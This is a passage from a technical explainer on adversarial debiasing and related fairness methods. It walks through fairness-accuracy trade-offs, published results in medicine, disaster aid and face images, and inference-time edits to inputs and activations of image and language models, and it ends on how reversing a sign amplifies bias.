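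The theorem doesn't require that last loss. Between ρ = 5 and ρ = 50, the floor rose by 0.4 points, but the sum of the error rates rose by 6.5 and ended at more than twice the floor. The encoder probably discarded information about income along with information about sex. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have no parity gap and would misclassify 25% of people. At ρ = 50, the network's error had risen about halfway from its original level to 25%.

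The theorem's lower bound on error also poorly predicts how much accuracy is lost at moderate adversary weights. Income is hard to predict from census records, so the network without an adversary already had an error rate far above the bound. Such a model can move towards parity partly by changing which people it misclassifies, so its total error need not rise as fast as the bound.

Both groups had higher error rates at ρ = 50, and women's rose by about half, from 8.0% to 12.4%. Zhao and Gordon also prove that similar representations lead to similar error rates if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups. They describe the difference in error rates between the groups as gradually decreasing in this experiment, but it fell from 11.5 points to 10.6 and then rose to 11.2. They report one figure per setting and don't show how much results vary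 between random seeds, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Equalized odds and the best achievable trade-off

The theorem gives no such lower bound for equalized odds. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds, and its parity gap equals the difference in base rates, so the right side of the inequality is zero.

Requiring equalized odds can make an imperfect predictor much less accurate. Suppose a lender's records predict repayment well in group A and badly in group B, whose members have short credit histories. The best model identifies 90% of repayers in A with a 10% false positive rate, but only 70% in B with a 30% false positive rate. Unless the lender gets better information about B, it can equalize these rates only by making more errors in A. Better records would reduce this loss of accuracy, but no amount of data reduces the minimum loss under demographic parity.

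*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates the two kinds of accuracy loss separately. For each task, it plots two curves of accuracy against fairness. The label-space curve shows the best results for a hypothetical predictor that knows everyone's true label and group. The data-space curve shows the best results for a model that has to learn from the available inputs. Results between the two curves require better data, and results beyond the label-space curve are impossible.

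These curves cover photographs of celebrities, with combinations of sex and age as the attribute, and American census records, with age as the attribute. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space curve was almost flat at 100% accuracy. The data-space curve was about 20 points lower when large gaps between groups were allowed and about 40 points lower when only small gaps were. On these tasks, enforcing equalized odds strictly barely changes the accuracy possible in principle but lowers accuracy in practice by about 20 points.

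Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the data-space curve without adversarial training. They used an ordinary network to extract features, then a formula to find the encoder that makes h depend as much as possible on the label and as little as possible on the attribute. They traced the curve by repeating this for many values of λ.

They compared the curve with five earlier methods, including a standard adversary and Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy version. The standard adversary's results varied most between runs, but it could reach every level of fairness. Three methods that directly measure statistical dependence often came close to the best accuracy but could not reach every level of fairness.

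On a third dataset, FairFace, the task was to predict sex from a photograph, with race, divided into seven groups, as the sensitive attribute. The table compares the standard adversary with the estimated best result.

| Criterion | Adversary: accuracy | Adversary: gap | Estimated best: accuracy | Estimated best: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | 93.4% | 1.3 points | 96.2% | 0.3 points |
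| Equalized odds | 91.6% | 3.0 points | 97.9% | 1.1 points |
| Demographic parity | 92.5% | 6.1 points | 94.4% | 3.1 points |

The adversary's accuracy was two to six points below the estimated best, and its gaps were two to five times as large. Some of this shortfall may not be real, because Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated the curves from all the data without holding any back for testing, and overfitting could make the curves too high. But their method also isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, which could make the curves too low.

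They also evaluated more than 1,000 existing image models. On FairFace, a few of those trained on large outside datasets did better than the data-space curve. This fits the idea that better data can improve both accuracy and fairness, which changing λ cannot do once a model is on the curve.

### Accuracy measured on biased labels

All of these accuracy losses are measured against the recorded labels. If the labels are biased, a model can score lower for predicting correctly where a label is wrong.

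Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and 50 in each group are able to do the job. The managers hired the 50 able men but only 30 of the able women. A model that picks the 50 able people in each group differs from the records on 20 women, so its measured accuracy is 90%. A model that reproduces the managers' decisions scores 100%. Debiasing seems to lower accuracy by 10 points, although it has corrected 20 mistakes. Zhao and Gordon's floor has the same problem. Calculated from the records, it is 20 points, but the true base rates are equal, so the real floor is zero.

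Parikh and colleagues tested how far biased labels can distort a fairness measurement. In the experiment described earlier, shrinking the outlines drawn around women's faces eventually made the measured gap smaller than the true one. Enlarging the outlines for half of the women made the measured gap larger, at 8.3 points when the true gap was 1.7. These figures cover only the gap between groups, but accuracy is measured with the same labels, so the measured loss of accuracy from closing the gap can be wrong too.

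Their experiment on skin lesions comes closer to measuring how much accuracy is lost when fairness improves. They used 2,394 images, and for half of those showing darker skin, they used outlines from annotators who drew loosely. They then scored models against more careful outlines. The score was the area inside both the predicted and careful outlines, as a percentage of the area inside either. Ordinary training gave a score of 81.7, with a 19.6-point gap between lighter and darker skin. Adding an adversary narrowed the gap to 13.9 points and lowered the score to 80.3, which looks like a typical trade-off.

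Their own method scored 87.4 with a gap of 6.2 points. It learns each group's annotation style and then draws every outline in the style of the group with the more reliable labels. Fairness therefore did not require the loss of accuracy that came with the adversary. In this case the labels needed correcting, and removing group information from h could not do that.

### Penalties, reweighting and post-processing

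The main alternatives to an adversary do not require two networks to compete.

A direct penalty adds a measure of unfairness to the task loss, such as λ times the difference between the groups' average predictions. Training minimizes a single loss, which avoids the circling and divergence of adversarial training. But a penalty controls only the quantity it measures, in this example the difference in averages.

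Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, so that the label and the attribute become unrelated in the weighted data. The usual weight is

(share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

In the invented lender's data, half of the people belong to group B and 45% of everyone would repay, but only 15% of people are in B and would repay. Each repayer in B therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.15 = 1.5, and each repayer in A gets 0.75. Both groups then have a weighted repayment rate of 45%. This makes the attribute and its proxies less useful to the model, but h can still reveal them. Zhao and Gordon suggest combining the two approaches by using weights to balance the base rates while the encoder learns.

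Post-processing, such as Hardt and colleagues' adjustment of predictions by group, needs no retraining. But it requires everyone's sensitive attribute and leaves the representation h unchanged, so it offers no protection if someone else will use h.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* compares several of these methods on the Adult data, with sex as the attribute. The paper also proposes one of the penalties, which measures the distance between the groups' whole distributions of predictions instead of comparing only their averages. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

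| Method | Accuracy (%) | Parity gap (points) | Gap in true positive rates (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness measure | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 16.5 ± 0.9 | 8.4 ± 3.2 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Penalty on average predictions | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Penalty on mutual information | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 0.7 ± 0.4 | 12.5 ± 2.4 |
| Penalty on maximal correlation | 80.1 ± 1.4 | 3.8 ± 0.8 | 6.8 ± 3.8 |
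| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty (their own) | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |
| Post-processing for equal opportunity | 80.3 ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 1.7 | 2.1 ± 1.4 |

Compared with no treatment, the adversary lowered accuracy by four points, left the average parity gap unchanged and widened the gap in true positive rates. The standard deviation of 7.5 points suggests that some runs removed much of the gap while others made it worse.

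But Zhao and Gordon's adversary reached 83.4% accuracy with a parity gap of 3.2 points on the same census data and attribute, close to the best penalty in the table. It lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points compared with their own untreated network, while the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty lowered it by 2.6. The two experiments used different networks and data splits, so they don't establish which method is better. They do suggest that the adversary did poorly in the table because of how the researchers trained it, not because of a limit of the method.

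The training settings are one possible cause. The researchers list Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 for their census models, while Acuna and colleagues saw Adam diverge in adversarial training at rates above 0.001. Teams comparing methods often give them all similar settings, which puts the method that is hardest to train at a disadvantage. That disadvantage is realistic, since many engineers would do the same.

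Teams with no stake in whether adversaries beat penalties provide better evidence, and they found little difference between the two. In Parikh and colleagues' skin experiment, two direct penalties scored 79.6 and 79.8, with gaps of 13.6 and 13.9 points, while the adversary scored 80.3 with a gap of 13.9. On FairFace, Dehdashtian and colleagues found that a penalty on statistical dependence did better than the adversary for equalized odds, with 93.4% accuracy and a gap of 2.1 points. For equal opportunity, the two methods had equal gaps, and the adversary was 2.4 points more accurate.

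*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in medical imaging in which several fairness methods did not consistently outperform ordinary training. The methods included adversarial debiasing, penalties for differences between the groups' features, and training that focuses on the worst-performing group.

A direct penalty is the sensible first choice for a single model with a fixed use, since it is easier to train and seems to perform about as well as an adversary. An adversary is easier to justify when other people will build on h, or when the attribute has many values or combinations that a simple penalty would miss.

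### Results in medicine and disaster aid

Applied systems usually combine an adversary with other techniques, which makes the adversary's own contribution hard to isolate.

In *FairEnc*, Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu (2026) trained a model to detect glaucoma. They started from CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, and trained it on pairs of eye scans and doctors' notes from a dataset of 10,000. One adversary with four outputs was trained to predict race, gender, ethnicity and language from the image features. A second component penalized mutual information between the features and these attributes. A language model also rewrote the notes, removing demographic details or replacing them with random ones, and the text encoder learned to encode all versions of a note alike.

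In the first test, the model matched images with descriptions of the disease, without a separately trained classifier. The table shows AUROC for each racial group, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Asian patients | Black patients | White patients | Parity gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CLIP | 73.4 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 9.7 |
| FairEnc | 76.7 | 74.6 | 73.4 | 3.2 |

No racial group was worse off, and the group with the lowest score gained the most. The rewritten notes may account for part of the improvement, since they gave the model several versions of each note to learn from. When the researchers removed components one at a time and in pairs, the adversary and the rewritten notes together gave the highest overall AUROC, but the full system was fairer.

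The trade-off between fairness and accuracy, absent from the first result, returned when Elhabebe and colleagues tested the models on 1,158 photographs from 656 patients in Egypt, taken with a different kind of camera. FairEnc still had the smallest gaps by gender and age, but several competing models detected glaucoma better.

Rashid and colleagues built a system that predicts from chest X-rays whether a patient has no visible disease. It selects the parts of the image most relevant to the diagnosis and uses gradient reversal to hide race, or race and gender together. They measured how even accuracy was across subgroups by dividing the lowest subgroup accuracy by the highest, so 1 means all subgroups have the same accuracy.

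| Dataset and subgroups | Ordinary network: accuracy | Ordinary network: evenness | Stride-Net: accuracy | Stride-Net: evenness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 78.0% | 0.850 | 80.5% | 0.922 |
| CheXpert, race | 89.8% | 0.896 | 90.3% | 0.928 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race and gender | 78.9% | 0.918 | 80.6% | 0.879 |
| CheXpert, race and gender | 90.0% | 0.881 | 90.9% | 0.897 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but in the third row the subgroups became less even. The worst-served combination of race and gender may have lost accuracy or only gained less than the others. Rashid and colleagues don't report each subgroup's accuracy, so we can't tell which.

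The choice of network may also explain some of Stride-Net's gains. A vision transformer, the type of network its design is based on, had an evenness of 0.943 by race on MIMIC-CXR without any fairness method, higher than Stride-Net's 0.922. The published loss subtracts the adversary's loss even though the system already uses gradient reversal, so the code may reverse the gradient twice.

In *Toward Equitable Recovery*, Yesmin and Akter (2025) used gradient reversal to help prioritize aid after the 2022 floods in Bangladesh. Their model predicts the economic damage in each of 87 subdistricts from features such as poverty, flood depth and damaged roads. The adversary is trained to predict which of 11 districts a subdistrict belongs to. Yesmin and Akter used 70 subdistricts for training and 17 for testing.

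| λ | Average error ($ million) | Largest difference between districts' average predictions ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.64 | 6.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.78 | 4.87 |
| 1 | 2.89 | 3.82 |
| 2 | 3.14 | 3.54 |

At λ = 1, the average error in the Haor, a flood-prone wetland region, fell from $3.50 million to $2.89 million. Elsewhere it rose 36%, from $2.12 million to $2.89 million. Yesmin and Akter describe this as intentional redistribution. Twelve of the 17 test areas changed position in the priority ranking, so the adversary would have made some communities wait longer for aid.

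Smaller differences in predicted damage between districts are not clearly fairer, because the actual damage differed. Sunamganj district alone lost $159.6 million. A model that predicted the same damage everywhere would score perfectly on the last column of the table but would deprive the worst-hit places of aid. Equal errors across regions are a better goal. In Sunamganj, the average error did fall, from $3.89 million to $2.73 million.

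These results need checking before anyone relies on them. There are only 17 test areas, so most districts have just one or two. Yesmin and Akter report equal errors for the two regions in the text, but a table shows a remaining gap of $0.67 million. They also state that their data match the official damage total of $405.5 million, but the average damage per subdistrict implies a total of about $708 million.

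### Plotting the trade-off and choosing a point

A plot of many runs can show whether a slightly different λ would have been much better, which a single result such as "83% accuracy with a 3-point gap" can't. The plot has the fairness gap on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a point for every combination of λ and random seed, all measured on validation data. The best models are at the top left.

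The sweep should include λ = 0 and extra values wherever the results change quickly. Zhao and Gordon went from 5 straight to 50, which left a wide range untested where accuracy starts to fall sharply. Other settings should stay the same during the sweep. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* tested five weights from 0 to 1 with the weight of its other added loss fixed, and chose 0.5 based on validation data.

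Five to ten seeds per λ may be too few when training is unstable. If the gap has a standard deviation of 7.5 points across runs, as the adversary's did on the Adult data, the average of ten runs still has a standard error of 2.4 points. The single best run is partly luck, so it is better to plot the average and spread for each λ as well as the separate runs.

Two reference points make the plot easier to judge: the model without an adversary, and a model that gives everyone the most common answer and so has no gap. Randomly choosing one of these models for each person can achieve any point on the straight line between them, so a method is useful only if it lies above that line.

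On the Adult data, Zhao and Gordon's adversary at ρ = 5 easily beat random mixing, with 83.4% accuracy compared with about 77% for mixing at the same gap. The adversary in the Cauchy-Schwarz comparison did worse than random mixing, which could match its 16.3-point gap at about 85.5% accuracy, four points higher than the adversary's.

The next step is to calculate what each increase in λ buys. For Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the prices are:

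| Change in ρ | Gap closed (points) | Overall error added (points) | Error added per point of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None to 1 | 7.6 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1 to 5 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 5 to 50 | 0.4 | 3.5 | about 9 |

The Bangladesh model shows similar diminishing returns. Raising λ from 0 to 1 added $0.25 million to the average error and reduced the difference between districts by $2.72 million. Raising it from 1 to 2 added another $0.25 million of error but reduced the difference by only $0.28 million.

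Where accuracy falls this sharply as fairness improves, the point just before the drop is a good default. If a law or policy sets a maximum gap, the λ to choose is the most accurate one whose gap stays below the maximum even at the upper end of its confidence interval. If the task sets a minimum accuracy, it is the fairest one that meets the minimum, as in Han and colleagues' work, which allowed a loss of up to 5%. It is best to fix the rule before seeing the plot, because almost any point can look reasonable afterwards.

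A smaller gap between groups may come only from harming the better-off group, so each group's error rates need to be compared with the untreated model's before λ is chosen. The next step is to choose one trained model at that λ and measure it once on test data that played no part in the choice, because people will be subject to that model's decisions and its gap may be well above the average for its λ.

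## Changing the inputs or activations of a finished model

The adversarial debiasing described so far changes a model's weights, but people who use a model often can't retrain it. They may rent it from a supplier, lack the original training data, or find a large language model too expensive to retrain. They can still train an attribute predictor on the finished model's features. Engineers then pass the predictor's gradient back through the frozen layers and use it to change the input x or an internal activation (the numbers one layer passes to the next) instead of the weights.

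### Updates with a size limit

Let J be a loss that is low when the predictor is uncertain, such as the distance between its prediction and an even split. The simplest update takes one step:

h′ = h − ε sign(∂J/∂h)

The sign function turns each number in the gradient into 1, −1 or 0, so no number in h changes by more than ε. The iterated version repeats a smaller step of size α:

h ← clip(h − α sign(∂J/∂h))

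If a number has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip returns it to the nearest value within ε of the original. The same updates work on an input, with x in place of h. Researchers developed both updates, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), to make classifiers fail.

In the earlier two-number example, h was (1, 0.5) and the predictor gave the true group a probability of σ(2h1), or 0.881. One step with ε = 0.4 lowers h1 to 0.6 and the probability to 0.769. One step with ε = 1.6 lowers h1 to −0.6, and the predictor then gives the wrong group a probability of 0.769. Ten steps of 0.1, within the same limit of 1.6, reach h1 = 0, where the prediction is 50/50 and the gradient is zero. But an edit that ignores the task can damage task performance. The task head also uses h1, so at h1 = 0 its probability for the true label has fallen from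 0.818 to 0.622.

Unlike encoder training, which produces one set of weights for everyone, this approach makes a separate change for each input, and the model returns to its old behaviour as soon as the changes stop. The limit ε directly caps the size of each change, whereas λ only sets how much task performance the encoder loses. The predictor is often fixed too, so the edit has to defeat only one network, which can't learn new cues in response.

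Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a predictor computes its score from 10,000 numbers, with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each. Changing every number by 0.05 in the right direction lowers the score by 5, enough to cut the predicted probability of a group from 92% to 8%.

### Altering photographs before classification

Wang and colleagues applied this idea to photographs of faces in a method called fairness-aware adversarial perturbation (FAAP). They train a network, the generator, that takes a photograph and outputs the change to add to it, so they don't need to calculate a gradient for each new photograph. The adversary is a second network, the discriminator, which predicts the person's gender from features in the finished model's last convolutional layer.

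The two networks train in turn while the finished model stays frozen. The discriminator lowers its cross-entropy L_D on the altered photographs. The generator then lowers

−L_D − α H + β L_task

where H is the entropy of the discriminator's prediction (included so that the generator doesn't just make it confidently wrong), L_task is the finished model's error on the altered photograph, and α and β are weights. Clipping keeps the change to each pixel value within ε = 0.05, which is 5% of the full range if values run from 0 to 1. Training requires gender labels, but afterwards the generator needs only the photograph.

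Wang and colleagues tested FAAP on two face-photo datasets, CelebA and LFW, with separate classifiers for different labels. The equalized-odds gap in the table combines the differences between men and women in false positive and false negative rates.

| Data and label | Accuracy, before → after | Parity gap, before → after | Equalized-odds gap, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA, smiling | 92.6% → 92.5% | 0.175 → 0.143 | 0.077 → 0.033 |
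| CelebA, attractive | 82.4% → 79.7% | 0.502 → 0.270 | 0.568 → 0.062 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 95.6% → 94.5% | 0.179 → 0.135 | 0.530 → 0.101 |
| LFW, smiling | 90.4% → 89.8% | 0.335 → 0.291 | 0.147 → 0.053 |
| LFW, wavy hair | 78.7% → 78.0% | 0.171 → 0.124 | 0.155 → 0.065 |
| LFW, young | 83.8% → 81.3% | 0.351 → 0.228 | 0.552 → 0.291 |

(The figures here follow the paper's tables, because its text attributes some of the figures for "attractive" to the blond-hair test.) The parity gap shrinks less than the equalized-odds gap, as expected when base rates differ and the generator must also preserve the recorded labels.

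Altering the photographs often worked about as well as retraining. For "attractive", a classifier trained with an adversary from the start was 79.6% accurate with an equalized-odds gap of 0.072. For "young", retraining left almost the same gap as FAAP (0.287), but accuracy was 83.9%, 2.5 points higher than with FAAP. Using FAAP on top of adversarial training narrowed the gap further in all six tests but lowered accuracy by up to three points.

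The generator's task objective complicates the interpretation, because a capable generator could recognise a smile by itself and add a pattern that makes the classifier predict "smiling". This would correct the classifier's mistakes even if the classifier still used gender. Wang and colleagues found something like this using heat maps, which mark the image regions that most affect a prediction. When they trained the generator on the task alone, it corrected some errors of classifiers that they had deliberately made unfair, but those classifiers still relied on the eyes or hair to detect a smile. With the full objective, the heat maps centred on the mouth. These are selected examples, all from photographs that the classifier had originally misclassified.

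Wang and colleagues also tried FAAP on two commercial face-analysis services whose models they couldn't inspect. They trained a generator against two of their own smile classifiers, then uploaded about 20,000 CelebA test photographs with and without the generator's changes.

| Service | Accuracy, before → after | Parity gap, before → after | Equalized-odds gap, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
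| Alibaba | 90.2% → 89.9% | 0.177 → 0.148 | 0.095 → 0.037 |
| Baidu | 90.5% → 87.6% | 0.182 → 0.141 | 0.104 → 0.039 |

The changes carried over to both services, although Baidu's accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The paper's conclusion reports a loss of less than 1.7%, which obscures Baidu's larger drop. The test covers only smiling, and its photographs come from the same collection as the generator's training data. Wang and colleagues call the result a side product and still consider the method impractical for some services of this kind.

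*Fairness Reprogramming* (2022) adds the same pattern, called a "fairness trigger", to every image, either as a border or as a patch that replaces part of the picture. This would shift everyone's score by the same amount in a purely linear model, but in a neural network the trigger's effect can depend on the rest of the image, so it can differ from person to person.

### Changing a language model's activations

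In *Fairness Mediator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) edit activations inside language models. Their predictor doesn't need anyone's demographic data. For each attribute, such as religion, they had ChatGPT list stereotypes and write sentences that end with a group's name, such as "The violence was carried out by a Muslim". They cut each sentence just before the name and gave it to the language model they wanted to debias. The predictor learns to map the model's activations at the last remaining word to the probability the model gives each group as the next word.

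Each attribute has 1,000 of these prompts, and each layer has its own predictor, a network with 1,024 hidden units. The activations come from the layers' feed-forward blocks, where earlier research found that models store associations between things and facts. Xiao and colleagues edit only the layers whose predictors do best on held-out prompts, which means nine of 32 layers in the smaller models and 11 of 40 in a larger one. For physical appearance, the best nine were all between layers 19 and 30.

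When someone asks the model a question, the system adds a little random noise to the activations in those layers, then takes up to 20 PGD steps towards an equal predicted probability for every group. It stops early if the prediction is already close to equal. The limit ε is three to nine times the standard deviation of the layer's activations, so the edits can be large.

The main test was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some contexts contain the answer, and others are ambiguous, so that the right answer is "unknown". The bias score runs from −100 to 100. Positive scores mean answers that fit stereotypes, negative scores mean answers that go against them, and zero means no lean either way. These are the results for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B:

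| Attribute | Answer in context, before → after | Ambiguous context, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 4.5 → 0.4 | 11.9 → 0.1 |
| Physical appearance | 13.7 → 0.9 | 4.8 → −1.8 |
| Religion | 10.1 → −1.2 | 9.7 → −1.3 |
| Socioeconomic status | 10.4 → 0.8 | 7.6 → −0.5 |
| Race | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.0 |

Across nine attributes, the scores moved 84% closer to zero for informative contexts and 80% closer for ambiguous ones. The best alternative, which fine-tunes the model on sentences with the groups swapped, did worse overall.

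But a model that guesses also scores about zero, and the edited model was close to guessing. Each question has three options, so guessing is right 33% of the time. At the chosen settings, the model answered 37.5% of the age questions and 32.6% of the religion questions correctly. Accuracy across the benchmark fell by 3.6%, partly because the model over-corrected. For example, if the context established that a boy was good at maths, it might still answer "the girl".

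When Xiao and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random changes, the bias scores for age stayed at 4.0 and 11.9, close to the originals. This shows that the predictor's gradient matters and that the edits did more than disrupt the model. The size of the gradient's effect is uncertain, though. Across seven values of the size limit, the religion score for informative contexts ranged from −1.2 to 6.7 with no clear pattern, and they chose the limit using a tenth of each attribute's questions.

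They found no loss of general ability. On MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, all four models matched their original accuracy to two decimal places in every category. They credit early stopping, but their published procedure adds the random noise before it checks whether to stop, so at least a few answers should have changed. Perhaps the edits were inactive on these questions. If so, the test shows that the system can leave unrelated questions alone, but not that the edits are harmless when active.

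Preparing the predictors for a 13-billion-parameter model took 2.3 minutes per attribute, compared with 908 minutes for fine-tuning. Each answer then took about three times as long, 0.152 seconds instead of 0.050. The system handles one attribute at a time and needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services rarely provide.

Two methods avoid calculating a new gradient for every question. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses gradients once, to find the neurons that contribute most to a language model's prediction of someone's demographic group, and then holds those neurons at a constant value. *CogBias* (2026) subtracts a fixed direction from the activations, calculated as the difference between average activations in two contrasting sets of examples. Both methods need less compute to run, but they can't adjust the edit to a particular question.

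### Guiding an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. An attribute predictor can push each step towards a chosen mix of people. The aim is balance across many images, so each face can still look clearly male or female.

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, train a linear predictor on activations from the middle of a frozen generator. They produce 100 images at a time, add up the predicted probabilities to estimate each group's share, and compare the shares with a target such as 50/50. At each step, they update the activations of the whole batch:

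h ← h − γ ∂L/∂h

L is the distance between the estimated and target shares, and γ sets the strength. Editing activations was about seven times faster than sending the gradient back to the pixels.

If the predictor gives an image a probability p of being male, the gradient for that image is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.24 at p = 0.4 but 0.02 at p = 0.02, so the update mostly changes faces with p near 0.5. Parihar and colleagues found that these faces change easily, while making a randomly chosen, clearly female face male often distorts it.

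A model trained on celebrity photographs generated 10,000 faces for each attribute. The discrepancy between actual and target shares fell from 0.178 to 0.049 for gender, or from roughly a 63–37 split to 53–47. It fell from 0.334 to 0.113 for race and from 0.251 to 0.014 for eyeglasses. Image quality also improved on a standard measure, but that measure compares the images with a balanced set of photographs, so a more balanced mix of people improves the score even if no single picture looks better.

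A batch of faces that are all halfway between male and female can also satisfy the objective, because its estimated shares are 50/50. The published discrepancy averages a classifier's probabilities too, so it wouldn't distinguish this batch from one split evenly between male and female faces.

d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, close the loophole by assigning each image in the batch to a group and pushing it towards that group. At every step they recalculate the assignment that meets the target shares with the least change. Users describe the groups in sentences, such as "a photo of an old person", and a model that links images with text turns these into directions, so no one has to label images by group. A second term in the update favours unusual images, because guidance tends to make faces look alike. In one example, it turned every face to the front.

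D'Audiffret and colleagues compare their discrepancies for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, with published figures for other methods. The prompts name occupations but not gender, age or race. DiffLens uses labelled images to find the features that carry an attribute, then edits those features.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
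| Balancing Act | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

No method is best in every case, and *Balancing Act* hardly changes race. *Debias Anything* gives the most even results, but it still leaves a substantial imbalance, and its figures come from a single run. Images of male nurses remained hard to get because the generator rarely produces them. Steering one attribute can also shift another. When d'Audiffret and colleagues balanced how often a face generator produced people with eyeglasses, the mix of men and women also changed.

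### Altered images as training data

If retraining is possible, altered images can also balance the training data. In CelebA, women with arched eyebrows outnumber men with arched eyebrows by more than 15 to 1, so a classifier learns to use gender as a clue. Zhang and Sang (2020), in *Towards Accuracy-Fairness Paradox*, alter photographs of women until a gender predictor answers "male", keep the label "arched eyebrows", and add the results to the training data as if they were photographs of men. The update lowers

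λ × (gender predictor's loss for "male") + (1 − λ) × (task loss for the true label)

so that the change doesn't also erase the eyebrows. Here λ only balances these two aims.

The altered photographs still look like women to a human viewer, so Zhang and Sang tested whether the changes contain real information about gender. They altered every photograph to flip the predictor's answer, trained a new gender classifier on the altered photographs with the flipped labels, and tested it on unaltered ones. It was 55.6% accurate, while a classifier trained on unaltered photographs with flipped labels was 5.7% accurate. When they made the alterations with a predictor trained to resist such attacks, accuracy rose to 89.1%. Fooling a robust predictor seems to require changing features that differ between real men and women.

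Adding a fixed set of altered photographs barely helped. As training went on, the classifier learned to ignore the alterations, so the new photographs had little more effect than copies of the originals. Zhang and Sang call the resulting balance "fake". They instead attach the gender predictor to the classifier's own features and make new alterations after every pass through the data.

They tested this on CelebA and on handwritten digits. In the digit training data, 0 to 4 always had a red background and 5 to 9 a brown one, while the test data had both colours for every digit. The table converts their bias totals into the average gap per label, in percentage points. The gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier recognises that label. For digits, the groups are the two background colours.

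| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: gap | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 55.6% | 78 | 73.6% | 16 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 89.9% | 14 | 72.8% | 12 |
| Fixed altered images | 64.5% | 59 | 73.7% | 15 |
| New alterations after each pass | 80.6% | 32 | 74.0% | 12 |
| The same, with a robust predictor | 91.8% | 5 | 74.3% | 10 |

The full method reduced bias more than adversarial debiasing did on both datasets, without lowering accuracy. When Zhang and Sang stopped making new alterations partway through training, bias rose back towards its level with fixed images. Discarding photographs from the larger group until the groups were equal in size narrowed the CelebA gap further, to 7 points, but lowered accuracy by 7 points.

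### Edits that fool only the predictor

Zhang and Sang's classifier learned to ignore the alterations during training. A finished model may be unaffected by them from the start if the predictor relies on different features than the model does. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) warn that a predictor's boundary between two groups may not match the way the model uses the property. Moving an activation across that boundary would then change the predictor's output but barely change the model's behaviour.

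In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested how well such edits work on grammar rather than demographics. They edited activations in the language model BERT so that a predictor would classify a singular subject as plural. They then used predictors trained on separate data to measure whether the subject's number had really changed and whether the number of another noun in the sentence had stayed the same. No method did well on both measures at every layer, and edits that changed the subject's number more thoroughly also disturbed the other noun's number more. FGSM and PGD edits were more reliable in early and middle layers, and linear edits in later ones.

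That is a reason for caution about *Fairness Mediator*, which uses nonlinear predictors mostly in middle and later layers, although BERT is a much smaller model. Choosing ε carefully helps, and *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) recommends setting it by experiment because a larger limit changes the target property more thoroughly but also damages other properties.

Khorasani and colleagues propose using the model's own scores instead of a predictor. To make a model treat a subject as plural, they follow the gradient of the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". In their tests on two language models, this was more reliable than edits based on predictors. A fairness version could reduce the differences between the model's scores for the names of different groups. *Fairness Mediator* already partly does this, since its predictors are trained to reproduce those scores.

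As with trained encoders, it is safest to measure the model's decisions and also test the edited features with new attackers. Wang and colleagues measured the decisions but examined the features only in two-dimensional plots, which can't rule out that an attacker could recover the sensitive attribute.

### Every input and every new model

The finished model keeps its bias, so the protection works only if every input passes through the edit. Anyone who calls the model directly gets the original behaviour, and features stored from unedited inputs still reveal the attribute. An organisation using this approach has to put the edit and the model behind a single entry point and check that nothing bypasses it.

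Edits to activations are harder to transfer between models than edits to images. All face classifiers take pixels as input, and similar ones may respond to the same patterns, which would explain why FAAP worked on the commercial services. Activations have no shared meaning across models. In *CogBias*, the directions for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01 (identical directions would score 1). Parihar and colleagues found that a predictor trained on celebrity photographs did not work on Stable Diffusion, and had to train a new one on 10,000 images that Stable Diffusion had generated. A supplier's update can cause the same failure without warning, so users need to repeat the fairness tests whenever the model changes.

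## Reversing the sign: amplified bias and other misuse

Suppression and amplification can differ by a single sign in the code. Reversing it trains the encoder to lower the adversary's loss instead of raising it. Training then becomes more stable because both networks minimize the same loss. If the adversary's loss falls smoothly throughout a run meant to suppress the attribute, the sign may be wrong.

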